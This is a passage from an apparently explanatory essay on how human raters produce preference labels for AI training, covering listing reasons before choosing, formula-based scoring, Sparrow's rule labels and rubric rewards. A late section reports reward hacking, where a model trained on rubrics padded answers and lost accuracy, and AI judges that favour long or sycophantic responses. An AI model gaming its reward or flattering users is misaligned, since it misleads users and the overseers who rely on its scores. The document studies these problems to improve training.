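Changing the irrelevant third beer moved the $2.80 beer's share by 10 percentage points among students who chose confidentially and by 34 among those who expected to justify their choices. Across the beers and a similar set of cars, the shift averaged about 17 points more in the second group. In Simonson's statistical model, adding an option clearly worse than a product multiplied the odds of choosing that product by about 3.2 when choices were confidential and by 5.0 when students might have to justify them.

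He also had a small group of graduate students think aloud. One student, who had rated distance as far more important than variety in a supermarket, first chose the nearest of three shops. The student then noticed that the second shop had more items than the third and was half a mile closer, and switched to the second. That comparison is a good reason to prefer the second shop to the third, but not to the nearest one.

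The results for a second effect, people's tendency to favour a middle option, were weaker. Simonson thought a middle option would also be easy to defend. In a pilot study with 147 students, expecting to justify the choice strengthened this tendency. In the main study it made almost no difference, perhaps because students in the public condition did not strongly expect to have to justify their choices. They rated the likelihood at an average of only 4.2 on a scale from 0 to 10.

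This effect requires a third option, so it can't occur when raters compare only two responses. It conceivably could when they rank four to nine at once, as OpenAI's InstructGPT raters did. The motive behind it applies more widely, because a rater who expects an audit but doesn't know the auditor's taste is safest choosing the response whose advantages are hard to dispute.

The record that lets an auditor catch a rater who skims also gives an honest rater a reason to prefer whatever is easy to defend, which complicates one of the main arguments for listing first. Simonson's students wrote nothing before choosing and only expected to explain themselves, so notes written after the label could create the same pressure. A developer who wants to deter skimming without making raters cautious might check whether they have read the responses without auditing their opinions.

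### From posters to pairs of responses

For AI responses, length, formatting and hedging are probably the counterparts of the cat posters. A rater can easily see that a response is longer, has clear headings or advises consulting a professional, and can say so briefly without expecting anyone to disagree. Soundness is often harder to put into words. It may depend on reasoning that doesn't skip a step, or on advice that would work for this particular user and not just for users in general.

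Suppose someone asks for help writing to a friend whose father has died. Response C is three plain sentences that sound like a friend wrote them. Response D is a guide with headings, six sample phrases, a reminder that everyone grieves differently and a suggestion to mention counselling. A rater reads both and feels that C is right. When asked to list considerations, the rater quickly writes "thorough", "well organized" and "sensitive to different needs" for D, then writes "short" for C and can't think of anything else.

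Suppose C scores three points higher than D on how well it suits the occasion, while D scores one point higher on each of coverage, layout and caution. If suiting the occasion carries 40% of the weight and the other three criteria share the rest equally, C leads by 0.6 points. If writing the list cuts the weight on suiting the occasion to 20%, D leads by 0.2 points, even though the rater's scores haven't changed. The preference flips once that weight falls below 25%.

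Lambert lists a preference for longer responses among the known rater biases. If analyzing reasons affects judgments of responses as it did judgments of posters, listing considerations first could strengthen that bias by giving raters a respectable way to express it. Since all raters can see the headings, the resulting error would probably be bias rather than noise.

This step is an inference, and the poster experiment only partly supports it, because writing reasons didn't pull everyone to the same side. Two randomly chosen controls would have taken the same type of poster about 90% of the time, but two women who had written reasons would have done so only 52% of the time. Listing considerations first might therefore increase disagreement among a developer's raters, as well as or instead of making them all lean towards long answers.

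The argument is also weak for pairs like the one about card debt. The decisive fault in that pair takes one sentence to state, and a rater who has noticed it will find it easier to write down than anything about tone.

### How well the evidence holds up

The two most striking experiments had 49 and 43 participants and five items each. Wilson's group had shown in several earlier studies that giving reasons shifts attitudes, so evidence for the basic effect isn't limited to the jam study, but much of it comes from one set of collaborators. No large independent replication of the jam or course study seems to have appeared, and Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel give no sample size for their teaching version.

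A better-known, related theory has replicated poorly. The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis claimed that people make better complex decisions when they are distracted than when they think. In an early study, 60% of distracted participants chose the best of four fictional cars, against 25% of those who deliberated. According to the MIT Press Reader extract, many researchers then failed to reproduce the effect, and in a test with almost 400 people, about 60% chose the best option whatever they did beforehand.

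That failure removes what had looked like separate support for the idea that thinking spoils decisions. It doesn't refute Wilson and Schooler, who compared writing reasons with not writing them and did not claim that distraction helps. Deliberation did no measurable harm in the large test, but the participants were judging lists of stated features, so little of what they judged was hard to put into words.

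In the same extract, Newell and Shanks make two specific criticisms of the jam study. One is that students may have matched their ratings to their reasons because they expected someone to check for consistency. The discarded sheets, the second experimenter and the covered box all made this less likely, though students might still have wanted to feel consistent in private. For preference labels, this criticism supports the case against listing first. A labelling project keeps the list, and an auditor may well compare it with the choice, so any pressure to be consistent would be stronger than it was in the laboratory.

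Their other criticism should reassure developers more. Most students tasted all five jams before they wrote anything, so they were explaining flavours from memory, and they may have best remembered what was easy to describe. In an early version, five students wrote their reasons straight after each jam, and their ratings agreed better with the experts, but five students are too few to show much. Raters normally have both responses on the screen while they write, which removes the delay. The delay can't be the whole explanation, though, because people could also see the posters while they wrote about them.

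Researchers disagree about whether people lack access to their own reasons. The classic evidence that they do comes from a 1977 article by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, which describes shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right and said it was of better quality. None mentioned its position. In a review of such research, *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks (2014) reply that the shoppers may have told the truth. If they looked from left to right and switched whenever the next pair seemed no worse, they would have ended up with the pair on the far right by judging quality.

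In a commentary published with Newell and Shanks's article, a philosopher adds that identical stockings give shoppers no real reason to prefer one over another, so any reason they offer must be wrong. People might report their reasons accurately when they have some. Others defend the older view. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept the criticism of how researchers measure awareness but think Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for unconscious influences. Hixon and Swann (1993) judged that earlier critics had qualified the claim that introspection misleads but had not dismissed it. Research on choice blindness, where people defend choices they never made, is part of the same dispute.

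Listing first could make labels worse even if raters know exactly why they prefer Response C, because spending five minutes writing about headings and coverage may lead them to give those features too much weight. This argument rests only on two claims, that writing changes how raters weigh considerations and that their original weights were better. The poster and jam studies are evidence for both claims in matters of taste. Practice may not fix the problem, since Wilson and colleagues mention a study in which people who analysed their reasons on four occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did so once.

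## The case that the effect depends on the task and the rater

The search experiments and the jam study may both be right, because they concern different kinds of judgment. Perhaps listing considerations first helps when raters can put the decisive evidence into words and check it, as with a web page. It may hurt when they can feel that one option is better but nothing they could write down would show it, as with jam.

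Sieck, Quinn and Schooler (1999), in *Justification effects on the judgment of analogy*, describe a single process that would produce both results. It is much the same shift in weights that Wilson's group used to explain the jam results, except that it can also help. Writing gives more weight to whatever is easy to express, whether that is what matters or something less relevant.

Suppose that in the card debt case Response A scores three points higher on tone and Response B scores two points higher on soundness. A rater who gives tone 70% of the weight and soundness 30% puts A ahead by 1.5 points. If writing about the missing debt reduces the weight on tone to 30%, and soundness gets the other 70%, B leads by 0.5 points. In the grieving friend example, a similar shift made the label worse.

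### Comparing two kinds of task

McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, gave people two tasks and asked some of them for reasons. In the intuitive task, people judged how much others would like various advertisements. In the analytic task, they estimated facts such as the length of the Amazon River. Giving reasons made their judgments of the advertisements worse and their estimates of the facts better.

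Nobody has a formula for how appealing an advertisement is, so a person's own reaction is a reasonable guide to how others will react. The length of the Amazon is easier to reason about, since one can start from the rough width of South America. The advertisement task resembles some preference labelling, because a rater often has to guess which response a user would like.

But McMackin and Slovic used only one task of each kind, so any other difference between advertisements and rivers could explain the reversal. Ayal, Rusou and colleagues (2015) also object in *Determinants of judgment and decision making quality* that McMackin and Slovic measured success differently in the two tasks, which makes the effects hard to compare.

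Their second experiment used one measure for both tasks, and its procedure was close to having raters list considerations first. Of the forty students, half chose which of two multiplications (a one-digit number times a two-digit number) looked larger, and half chose which of two men's faces looked nicer. In each task, ten students had to type their reasons for evaluating each item before every choice, while the other ten relied on intuition and wrote nothing.

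Each student judged all 28 pairs of eight items. The researchers then counted the circles in each student's choices, where the student preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Someone choosing at random would produce 14 circles on average.

| | Intuition, no reasons | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications: circles per student | 8.2 | 4.7 |
| Multiplications: correct choices | 56% | 68% |
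| Faces: circles per student | 0.4 | 2.5 |

The theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence is weak. Each group had only ten students, so a few erratic ones could have produced most of the circles among the faces. The difference between the groups on faces also falls short of the usual significance threshold in a two-sided test. In addition, the researchers told the students who wrote reasons that the best decisions come from logic, and told the others that they come from intuition. Either message could have changed the choices without any writing.

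For the faces, fewer circles don't necessarily mean better choices, because a student who always picked the man with the most hair would produce none.

The analytic half of the theory has more support. In *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, Isler and Yilmaz (2022) describe their earlier large online experiment, in which people had to explain each answer in at least one sentence. Scores rose on a test of questions with a tempting wrong answer. One well-known example asks what place you are in after overtaking the runner in second place. Many people say first, but anyone who tries to explain that answer has a good chance of noticing the mistake.

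### Judging well and explaining badly

Sieck and colleagues studied a task that looks analytic but that people find hard to explain. Students read pairs of short stories and rated how well they matched, from 1 ("extremely spurious") to 5 ("extremely sound"). In one story, a hawk gives feathers to a hunter who has shot at her and missed, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. A true analogy has different characters but the same plot. A country sells computers to a neighbour whose missiles missed, and the neighbour promises not to attack again. A look-alike also has a bird and a hunter, but the bird gives away her feathers first, and the hunter then kills her with an arrow fitted with them.

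People who aren't asked for reasons usually rate the true analogy higher. The experiment tested whether students would still do so after spending three minutes writing reasons for the rating they were about to give. Other students spent the time on a crossword or wrote down what they remembered of the first story.

In the first experiment, with 72 students, those who wrote reasons rated every kind of pair higher. They were also slightly worse at telling analogies from look-alikes, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. The second experiment had 128 participants and included a group who rated the stories immediately. Participants who wrote neither reasons nor recollections rated true analogies about 0.95 points above look-alikes. Among those who wrote reasons, the gap was 0.4 points, mainly because they rated the look-alikes higher.

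The general rise in ratings would matter little for preference labels, because adding the same amount to both responses doesn't change which one is rated higher. The narrower gap would matter, because it means that people partly lost the ability to tell a sound match from a superficial one, which is close to what a developer pays raters to do. Sieck and colleagues call the loss small, since participants varied a great deal. Combining both experiments, they estimate a probability of about 97% that writing reasons reduces this ability.

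The written reasons fit their explanation. Students mostly compared single events, such as an attack in each story, and wrote far less about the plot as a whole. When they did mention the plot, they gave details only about a fifth to a quarter of the time. In the first experiment, 42% of students' claims that two stories shared a deeper structure were about pairs that didn't. However, the explanation would lead one to expect students who wrote more about deeper structure to be better at spotting true analogies, and they were not reliably better.

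The students, like most of the jam tasters, wrote from memory, so raters with both responses on the screen might do better. Sieck and colleagues suggest that more precise reasons could reduce the harm. If so, having raters state exactly what a response gets wrong would probably be better than letting them write "well organized".

### An experiment that found no effect

Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, looked for harm from justification in one task and benefit in another, and found neither. Participants learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from their legs, antennae, wings and spots. For 110 people, the poison level was a simple weighted sum of these features. For another 144, the formula also multiplied features together, so remembering similar bugs worked better than adding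 up points.

The researchers expected that people who had to explain their judgments would switch to adding up points, which would help with the simple bugs and hurt with the complicated ones. Participants judged 250 bugs and learned the right answer after each. On 20 randomly chosen trials, those in the justification group had to explain their estimate so that someone else could reproduce it. The better another person could reproduce the estimate, the higher the participant's chance of winning a voucher.

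People who gave justifications were no more likely to add up points. When everyone then judged new bugs without giving justifications, the group that had given them earlier had an average error of 6.2 in both experiments, compared with 5.5 and 5.8 in the groups that never had. Chance alone would often produce differences this large. For the complicated bugs, the data were between five and six times as likely if justification had no effect as if it had one. For the simple bugs, they were about eleven times as likely if it had no effect as if it improved accuracy. The only clear change was that people became slightly less confident just after writing a justification.

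Asking for reasons brought no benefit with the simple bugs and did no harm with the complicated ones, which counts against the claims that it always makes people think more carefully or always spoils intuitive judgment. The results also count against the view that the type of task alone decides the effect, because the researchers had chosen the two tasks to produce opposite effects and did not find them.

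But participants in the experiment justified each estimate after making it, so the experiment did not test listing first. A justification could affect only later estimates, and the correct answers participants kept receiving would have corrected any bad habit it created. The closest counterpart in labelling is an occasional request to explain a choice already made. Such a request may leave the choices unchanged and perhaps move some answers from "much better" to "slightly better". In that case, if the developer records only which response won, the labels won't change.

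### What the rater knows

Wilson, Kraft and Dunn (1989) found that writing down reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics but not of those who knew a lot. Someone who knows little has few reasons, and the ones that come to mind may conflict with what they feel. A knowledgeable person has more reasons and has probably thought about how they fit together. A post on the psychology blog Mind Hacks, *when giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (2013), describes a similar finding about experts, whose explicit reasoning tends to agree with their intuitions.

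Knowledge may not be the whole explanation, since people who follow politics closely also tend to hold firmer views. An attitude that doesn't change doesn't become more accurate either, so if an expert's list only repeats what the expert already felt, writing it neither harms nor improves the label.

An expert can still gain from listing considerations on tasks with rules. In *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) tested 1,706 people on standard reasoning problems and found only equivocal evidence that slow thinking helped, and any benefit was small. They argue that it can help only people who know the rule the problem requires. A rater who doesn't know that paying off a 22% debt beats earning 6% could spend ten minutes writing about the card debt and still choose Response A.

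Knowledgeable raters therefore seem likely to benefit more from listing considerations, and with less risk. The risk may be greatest for people who judge well but lack the words to explain their judgments, such as a keen reader of poetry who has never had to discuss a poem.

### Who will read the list

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on accountability, the expectation that one may have to justify oneself to others, and concluded that its effects depend on the audience. People tend to move towards the audience's view when they know what it is. They are more likely to think self-critically when they don't know that view and are told, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain their thinking.

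A developer may get worse labels if it lets raters discover what the auditors like. If raters learn that an auditor usually approves of long answers, they can write lists that favour long answers. Hiding the auditor's preferences removes this incentive, but it doesn't guarantee careful thought. Simonson's students didn't know their classmates' opinions, and many still chose whichever beer was easier to defend.

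What the audience will judge also matters. A project that pays raters for matching the majority holds them accountable for outcomes, while one that checks whether their lists fit the responses holds them accountable for the process. Hoffmann and colleagues summarize several experiments in which people judged more accurately when they had to justify their process rather than the outcome, at least in tasks where they could weigh features and add them up.

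These experiments support process checks less strongly than they seem to, because most of them had no group that was free of accountability. Hoffmann and colleagues think the pressure to get the right outcome may have made people perform worse, and that explaining the process may have had no effect. In one of the studies they cite, people who had to justify their process also used irrelevant information more often. For preference labels, this suggests caution about bonuses for agreement, but it doesn't show that auditing lists will make raters more accurate.

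### Sorting common labelling tasks

The table applies these conditions to four kinds of prompt. Its entries are inferences, because none of the experiments above used pairs of AI responses.

| Prompt | What usually decides which response is better | Likely effect of listing first |
|---|---|---|
| Code and arithmetic | Whether the program runs or the sum is right | Helps raters who can do the checking |
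| Factual questions | Whether the claims are true | Helps raters who know the subject or look it up |
| Advice | Facts, and how well the advice suits the person | Helps with overlooked facts, may hurt on tone and fit |
| Humour and poetry | The reader's reaction | Hurts, though less for raters used to discussing such writing |

The prediction for code is the most likely to hold, because a rater can run a program or work through a calculation and report the result. Even so, a developer would do better to ask raters what happened when they ran the program than to ask them to list its good and bad points, since a rater who can't program may list tidy formatting and long comments.

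Listing considerations has a similar weakness when raters judge factual answers. A rater who doesn't know the subject and doesn't look anything up can still list exact dates and a confident tone as points in favour, even though a false answer can have both. A useful list would give a source for each disputed claim, similar to the pasted excerpts in the search-relevance study.

When raters judge advice, they can name some considerations, such as the card debt, but not others, such as the right tone for a grieving friend. Raters have spent years seeing how people react to what others say to them, so their first impression of tone deserves some trust. Few raters have had comparable feedback on their judgment of legal or medical advice.

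Most of the evidence for how good a joke is comes from whether it makes the reader laugh. A rater who has to list considerations first may prefer the joke with the cleverer premise to the one that made them laugh.

### Cases the theory does not settle

The type of prompt is only a rough guide to whether a list will help, because the effect depends on how the two responses differ. If a user asks for a limerick and one response has six lines, a rater can state and check the decisive fault even though the task is poetry. If two programs both work, the choice may depend on which one feels easier to read. A developer usually decides whether to require a list before anyone knows how the responses differ.

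The theory also makes no clear prediction about listing when the first impression is misleading and the correct analysis is difficult. For example, a long, confident argument may contain a subtle gap that most raters would neither sense nor find. Listing considerations could then replace one error with another, and which error is worse depends on how strongly the confident tone sways raters and how often they would find the gap.

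The course study challenges the theory more directly. The students evaluated attributes that were already in words, so the theory seems to predict a benefit, but their choices got worse. A plausible explanation is that the students could describe the attributes but not say how much each should count. Raters can seldom say that either, even when they can name every consideration, so this explanation makes the theory far less reassuring to a developer.

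Researchers also risk circular reasoning if they call a task intuitive because giving reasons made people worse at it. A developer could avoid this by testing the raters' lists directly. Some raters would compare pairs for which the better response is already known and write down their considerations. Others would see only the lists, without any stated verdict, and guess which response was better. If they often guessed right, raters can apparently put the decisive evidence into words. If they did no better than chance on pairs that raters judge well at first sight, a required list would probably leave out what matters.

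Where such a test gives no clear answer, a developer can use more than one method. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* describes a study in which 152 people guessed the dates of historical events, some after thinking carefully about their reasons and others by intuition within seven seconds. The researchers argue for combining the two kinds of judgment, which would make sense if their errors differ and partly cancel out. For preference labels, a developer could have some raters list considerations and others choose directly, though this could help only if the two groups don't share the same bias.

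## The case for scoring considerations separately and computing the preference

In the course study, students could apparently describe every attribute without knowing how much each should count. A developer could therefore leave the weighting to a formula. Raters would score each aspect of both responses, such as correctness and tone, but would never say which response is better. The formula would apply fixed weights to the scores and add them up, and the response with the higher total would be labeled as preferred.

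Supporters of this approach think people notice relevant facts better than they weigh them. A rater can see that Response A ignores the card debt, but may count that heavily in the morning and lightly in the afternoon. A formula gives it the same weight every time. If the developer has already set the weights, writing about headings and coverage can't lead raters to give them too much weight, which answers part of the case against listing first. Writing about them could still distort their scores.

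### Formulas against experts

Psychologists call a single overall score a holistic rating, and they call a set of separate scores disaggregated ratings. Much of the evidence for combining scores by formula comes from prediction studies. *Holistic Review in Race-Conscious University Admissions* (Arkes and Dent, 2020) cites a review by Grove and colleagues of 136 studies in fields from medicine to sales. Formulas predicted outcomes better than experts' intuition in about 46% of the studies, equally well in 48% and worse in 6%.

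In an early example, the psychologist Robyn Dawes examined graduate admissions in his own department at the University of Oregon. The faculty's overall ratings of accepted applicants correlated at only 0.19 with its assessment of the same students a year later. A simple combination of grades, test scores and the quality of each student's previous university correlated at 0.38. The comparison probably overstates the formula's advantage, because the department had presumably rejected the applicants it rated lowest, and a narrow range of ratings lowers a correlation.

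In admissions, grades and test scores come from records, whereas a preference rater has to judge correctness and tone on the spot. Dawes could also check the formula against a later outcome. A pair of responses has no such outcome, so a developer needs some other standard for choosing weights, such as the choices of trusted staff.

Arkes and Dent also describe a study of 50 physicians who said how likely they were to prescribe oestrogen in each of 12 cases. The physicians separately estimated the probability of each possible outcome and how much it mattered. Recommendations computed from those estimates bore little relation to what the same physicians said they would prescribe. Arkes and Dent conclude that people don't know the basis of their own decisions. That may be so, but the study doesn't show whether the computed recommendations were better than the physicians' own decisions. If the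 physicians prescribed well but estimated badly, following the formula would have made their decisions worse.

### Rating talks, colleges and job applicants

The US National Institutes of Health once declined to adopt separate ratings for grant proposals, saying that nobody had tested them on scientific material. *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations* (Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes, 2006) reports such a test, run at conventions. Some participants gave each talk one overall rating, and others rated it on five criteria.

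Separate ratings produced higher agreement between raters in four of the six sessions. Three of those differences were statistically significant, as was the difference across all six sessions combined. In a second experiment, on posters, separate ratings again produced higher agreement, but the difference could be due to chance.

The study measured agreement, so it can't show whether the raters picked out the better talks. We would also expect some gain in agreement because adding up five ratings cancels part of the random error in each, even if nobody has understood the talk any better. A developer could get that kind of improvement by collecting more labels.

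A later series of experiments comes closer to preference labels, because participants compared options in pairs. In *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010) showed people colleges described by four characteristics. Participants rated each college overall, rated each characteristic separately, and said which of two colleges they preferred. The researchers added up the separate ratings, both with equal weights and with weights based on how important each participant said the characteristics were.

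The totals matched people's pairwise choices better than their overall ratings did when there were 10 colleges, but not when there were 60. The totals also followed the four characteristics more closely than the overall ratings did, but this was almost guaranteed because each total was the sum of the ratings of those characteristics. In a third experiment, on job applicants, separate ratings generally distinguished more sharply between the most and least relevant characteristics. Participants in all three experiments still preferred giving overall ratings.

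These results support separate scoring over a single score from one to ten. They are much weaker evidence on whether it beats choosing between two responses, because Arkes and colleagues used people's pairwise choices as the standard for judging the other methods. In a labelling project, the formula would replace those choices.

### Delaying the overall judgment

A compromise is to collect separate scores but let people make the final decision. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019), in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, recommend this to companies deciding, for example, whether to buy a competitor. The company first chooses a few factors to assess, such as the quality of the target's management. People then score each factor from the relevant facts alone, ignoring the other factors and how important this one is. The board discusses the deal as a whole only after it has seen every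 score, unless somebody finds a deal-breaker, such as accounting fraud.

Kahneman said in an interview published in the NZ Herald that one purpose of the procedure is "basically to delay intuition". The delay matters because people form impressions quickly and revise them slowly. A director who likes the deal after ten minutes will interpret later facts in its favour.

The evidence goes back to 1956, when Kahneman was serving in the Israeli Army. Interviewers' overall ratings of recruits were predicting later success poorly, so he had the interviewers score six attributes instead, including punctuality, sociability and sense of duty. The simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than the old ratings had. Interviewers' intuitive predictions were also useful if they came after the scoring, and combining them with the average gave the best predictions.

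That is a good reason to keep an overall judgment, but it doesn't isolate the effect of delaying that judgment. The new interviews differed from the old ones in structure as well as in when interviewers gave their overall rating. Testing the delay alone would require interviewers to cover the same six attributes but give their overall rating first. There is less evidence for business decisions. A venture capital firm that adopted the procedure told Kahneman and colleagues that it saved time and improved several investments, but they expect that measuring its effects will take years.

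They also advise against fixed weights, partly because executives reject them and partly because one criterion may change the meaning of another. Wang and colleagues' raters for HelpSteer2 followed a similar order, scoring five aspects before choosing between responses. The army result suggests that a developer with both scores and choices might benefit from combining them.

Keeping both the separate scores and the overall rating also makes it possible to check how closely raters follow the criteria. Arkes persuaded an official at the US National Science Foundation to have four panellists score research proposals on each of the foundation's four criteria as well as overall. For three panellists, scores on the criteria almost entirely accounted for the overall ratings, though none of the three gave detectable weight to the quality of a proposal's theory. The fourth panellist's overall ratings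 followed the criteria much less closely, which the official had already suspected. That panellist may have been inconsistent or may have used criteria the foundation did not allow.

### Two sets of weights for the card debt

Suppose a rater scores the card debt responses from 1 to 5 on correctness, which covers whether the advice is sound. Response A gets a 3 because its figures are right but its conclusion is wrong.

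| | Correctness | Usefulness | Tone | Total with weights 40/30/30 | Total with weights 30/30/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Response B | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3.8 | 3.5 |

B wins with the first set of weights and A wins with the second. Both sets look reasonable. A developer building a tax adviser might choose the first, and one building a companion for lonely people might choose the second. With the weight on usefulness fixed at 30%, the winner changes when the weight on correctness falls below 36%.

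If the developer picks the second set, every rater who gives these scores produces a label for A, no matter how clearly they saw the problem with the debt, so the error would be bias rather than noise.

In response to such worries, Arkes and Dent argue that people who give an overall rating also weigh the components, but don't say how. The formula at least lets others see the weights. A developer who later decides that tone counted for too much can change one number and recompute every label instead of collecting new overall choices. Arkes and Dent go too far if they mean that hidden and explicit weights are interchangeable, since the course study suggests that scoring every attribute changes the outcome.

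The stated weights can also mislead, because a score's influence depends on how much it varies as well as on its weight. If correctness has a weight of 40% and its scores typically differ by half a point between responses, it moves the total by 0.2 points. If tone has a weight of 30% and its scores typically differ by a full point, it moves the total by 0.3 points. Tone then has more influence on the preference, even though the developer gave correctness more weight.

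No choice of weights can help if the form leaves out the decisive flaw. Suppose the form covers only factual accuracy, clarity and tone. Response A contains no false statement, so it might score 5, 5 and 5, while B scores 5, 4 and 2. A then wins under any weights that count clarity or tone at all. A rater who noticed that A leaves out the debt can record this only by lowering A's accuracy score, which then no longer measures accuracy. If asked simply to choose between the two responses, the same rater could pick B.

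### Rule-by-rule labels in Sparrow

DeepMind tried something close to separate scoring when it trained Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web for evidence. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes 23 short rules for the chatbot, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening." A rater received one rule, tried to get the chatbot to break it, and then recorded whether it had. Other raters chose the best of several responses in the usual way.

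The team also tested whether specific rules beat a general one. Raters held 1,078 conversations with an earlier version, trying to provoke either a particular violation or harm in general. New raters then judged the conversations against both the specific rules and a general rule against harmful statements. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.53 when the researchers counted a conversation as harmful if it broke any specific rule, and 0.37 for the general rule. Verdicts about harm were therefore more consistent when computed from narrow questions than when given directly, but choosing the better of two harmless answers is a different task.

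Narrow labels were also easier to learn from. The researchers trained one model to judge each rule separately and another to judge only whether a conversation broke any rule. Given one harmful and one harmless conversation, the rule-by-rule model ranked them correctly about 85% of the time and the general model about 77%. However, in at least 19 of the 566 conversations that raters checked for harm in general, they found harms that no specific rule covered.

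Sparrow didn't abandon overall choices. One of its methods generated several responses and picked the one with the highest combined score:

score = P × (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

P is the predicted chance that raters would prefer the response to an average one, and each r is the predicted chance that the response keeps a particular rule. Because the r values are multiplied, one value near zero drags the product down, but taking the root limits the effect on the score. If 23 rules enter the formula and a response almost certainly breaks one of them (r = 0.01) while keeping the rest, its score falls by only 18%. It would tie with an average response that broke no rules if raters preferred it about 61% of the time. For one broken rule to disqualify a response, the formula has to be designed to do that.

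The rule labels added information that overall choices lacked. When Glaese and colleagues trained the chatbot on preferences alone, raters liked its answers much more, but it broke the rules more often.

### Rubrics as rewards

Developers now use a similar idea on a larger scale, with AI judges doing most of the scoring. Each prompt has its own rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and the judge marks each criterion as met or not. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this a standard way to train models on tasks whose answers cannot be checked automatically.

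Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula. A response's score is the total weight of the good things it includes and the bad things it avoids, divided by the sum of all the weights. A rubric for the card debt might award 5 points for advising the user to pay off the card first, 3 for giving the yearly cost, 2 for acknowledging the user's effort to save, and 5 for not endorsing the plan. Response B would earn 13 of the 15 points, for a score of 0.87, and Response A would earn 2, for a score of 0.13.

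This rubric works well for the original pair, but it has no penalty for padding, so B would still score 0.87 with three more pages about the history of credit cards.

Mahmoud and colleagues found roughly this problem when they trained a small model on medical questions using a reliable AI judge. They then had three stronger AI systems compare the trained model with the original. The evaluators preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they weren't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

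The researchers suspect that the rubrics were lopsided. Criteria that reward a response for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead. This evidence is correlational, and the evaluators without a rubric were also AI systems with their own biases. But AI judges are known to favour long answers, so that bias wouldn't explain why they preferred the shorter originals.

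The education scholar Royce Sadler made a broader version of this complaint in a 2009 keynote on grading. He argued that marking by preset criteria has little theoretical backing and often leads to unsound judgments. He contrasted it with judging the work as a whole and then explaining the verdict.

Defenders of rubrics have several replies. A developer can add penalties for padding and error, or an open question about anything the form missed. DeepMind's general rule uncovered new harms in this way. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes finding and repairing defects in a rubric before training begins. Yang and colleagues instead remove a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the model never has a fixed list to exploit, and found that removing 30–50% worked best. Random removal makes the listed criteria harder to game, but it can't add missing ones.

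The danger is less immediate for human labels, because the responses already exist when raters score them and no model is adapting to the form. It arises when a developer trains a reward model on the computed labels and then trains a language model to get higher scores from that reward model.

### Weights a developer can read

A developer can estimate the weights from overall judgments instead of setting them by hand. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) started with Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, a long document on how they should behave. They used an AI model to turn it into 329 items that a judge could score and kept the 89 most useful for their experiments.

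Three open models, Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS, scored responses on these items and also ranked the same responses by how well they fit the constitution. The researchers then found the weights that best reproduced each model's rankings. For two responses, the method amounts to the Bradley-Terry formula, with a weighted sum of item scores as each response's score.

The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, yet the weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma. It was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Gemma's result shows how a numerical weight can reveal a preference that nobody intended. It doesn't show that human raters reward flattery, since all the rankings came from AI models.

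The researchers could then change that number to penalize sycophancy by different amounts. For each amount, they picked the highest-scoring response to each prompt and trained the models on those responses. To measure the effect, they had each model rate the same piece of writing after a user said they liked it and after a user said they disliked it. Stronger penalties substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings in all three models, even for a type of writing left out of training. Some gap remained, partly because the judge sometimes scored the more flattering response as less sycophantic.

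Praise can be deserved, so the judge scored sycophancy by comparing the response to a new one, generated from the same prompt without the user's opinion, and looking for a change in substance. A human rater who sees only two fixed responses can't make this comparison, so a "sycophancy" box on a rating form would measure something vaguer.

In another experiment, leaving something out of the rubric helped keep bias out of the trained models. The researchers altered preference labels for job recommendations so that they increasingly favoured gender stereotypes. The rubric had an item for treating men and women differently, but none for which jobs were recommended to each. Ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the models trained with them, while rubric-based rewards mostly didn't. The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers fitted the rubric weights partly to unaltered rankings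 from other tasks, which may have diluted the bias.

Gaebler and colleagues chose among existing responses, so their work doesn't show whether a model would learn to exploit their rubric under the kind of training Mahmoud and colleagues studied. A developer who follows their method also still has to collect some ordinary overall judgments, but perhaps only enough to estimate the initial weights.

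### When the scores are not separate

Raters often can't judge one aspect without thinking of the others, although everything so far assumes they can. An impressive product demonstration makes investors rate a company's managers more highly, which psychologists call a halo effect. If Response A's warmth raises its correctness and usefulness scores by one point each, its total with the first set of weights rises from 3.6 to 4.3, well ahead of B's 3.8. The formula was meant to limit tone to 30% of the result, but tone now also affects the result through the other two scores.

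AI judges have the same weakness. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. The bias combines several tendencies, such as favouring long or flattering answers. Adding aspects to the form won't remove a bias that all the scores share.

The usual remedy is to separate the judgments. A developer could give each aspect to a different rater, so the person checking the interest figures never scores the tone. But that person will still read the congratulations unless the developer removes them from the text, and the project now needs three raters instead of one.

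## Whether listing makes labels more consistent

One hope for listing first is that it would make raters' judgments steadier without handing the final choice to a formula.

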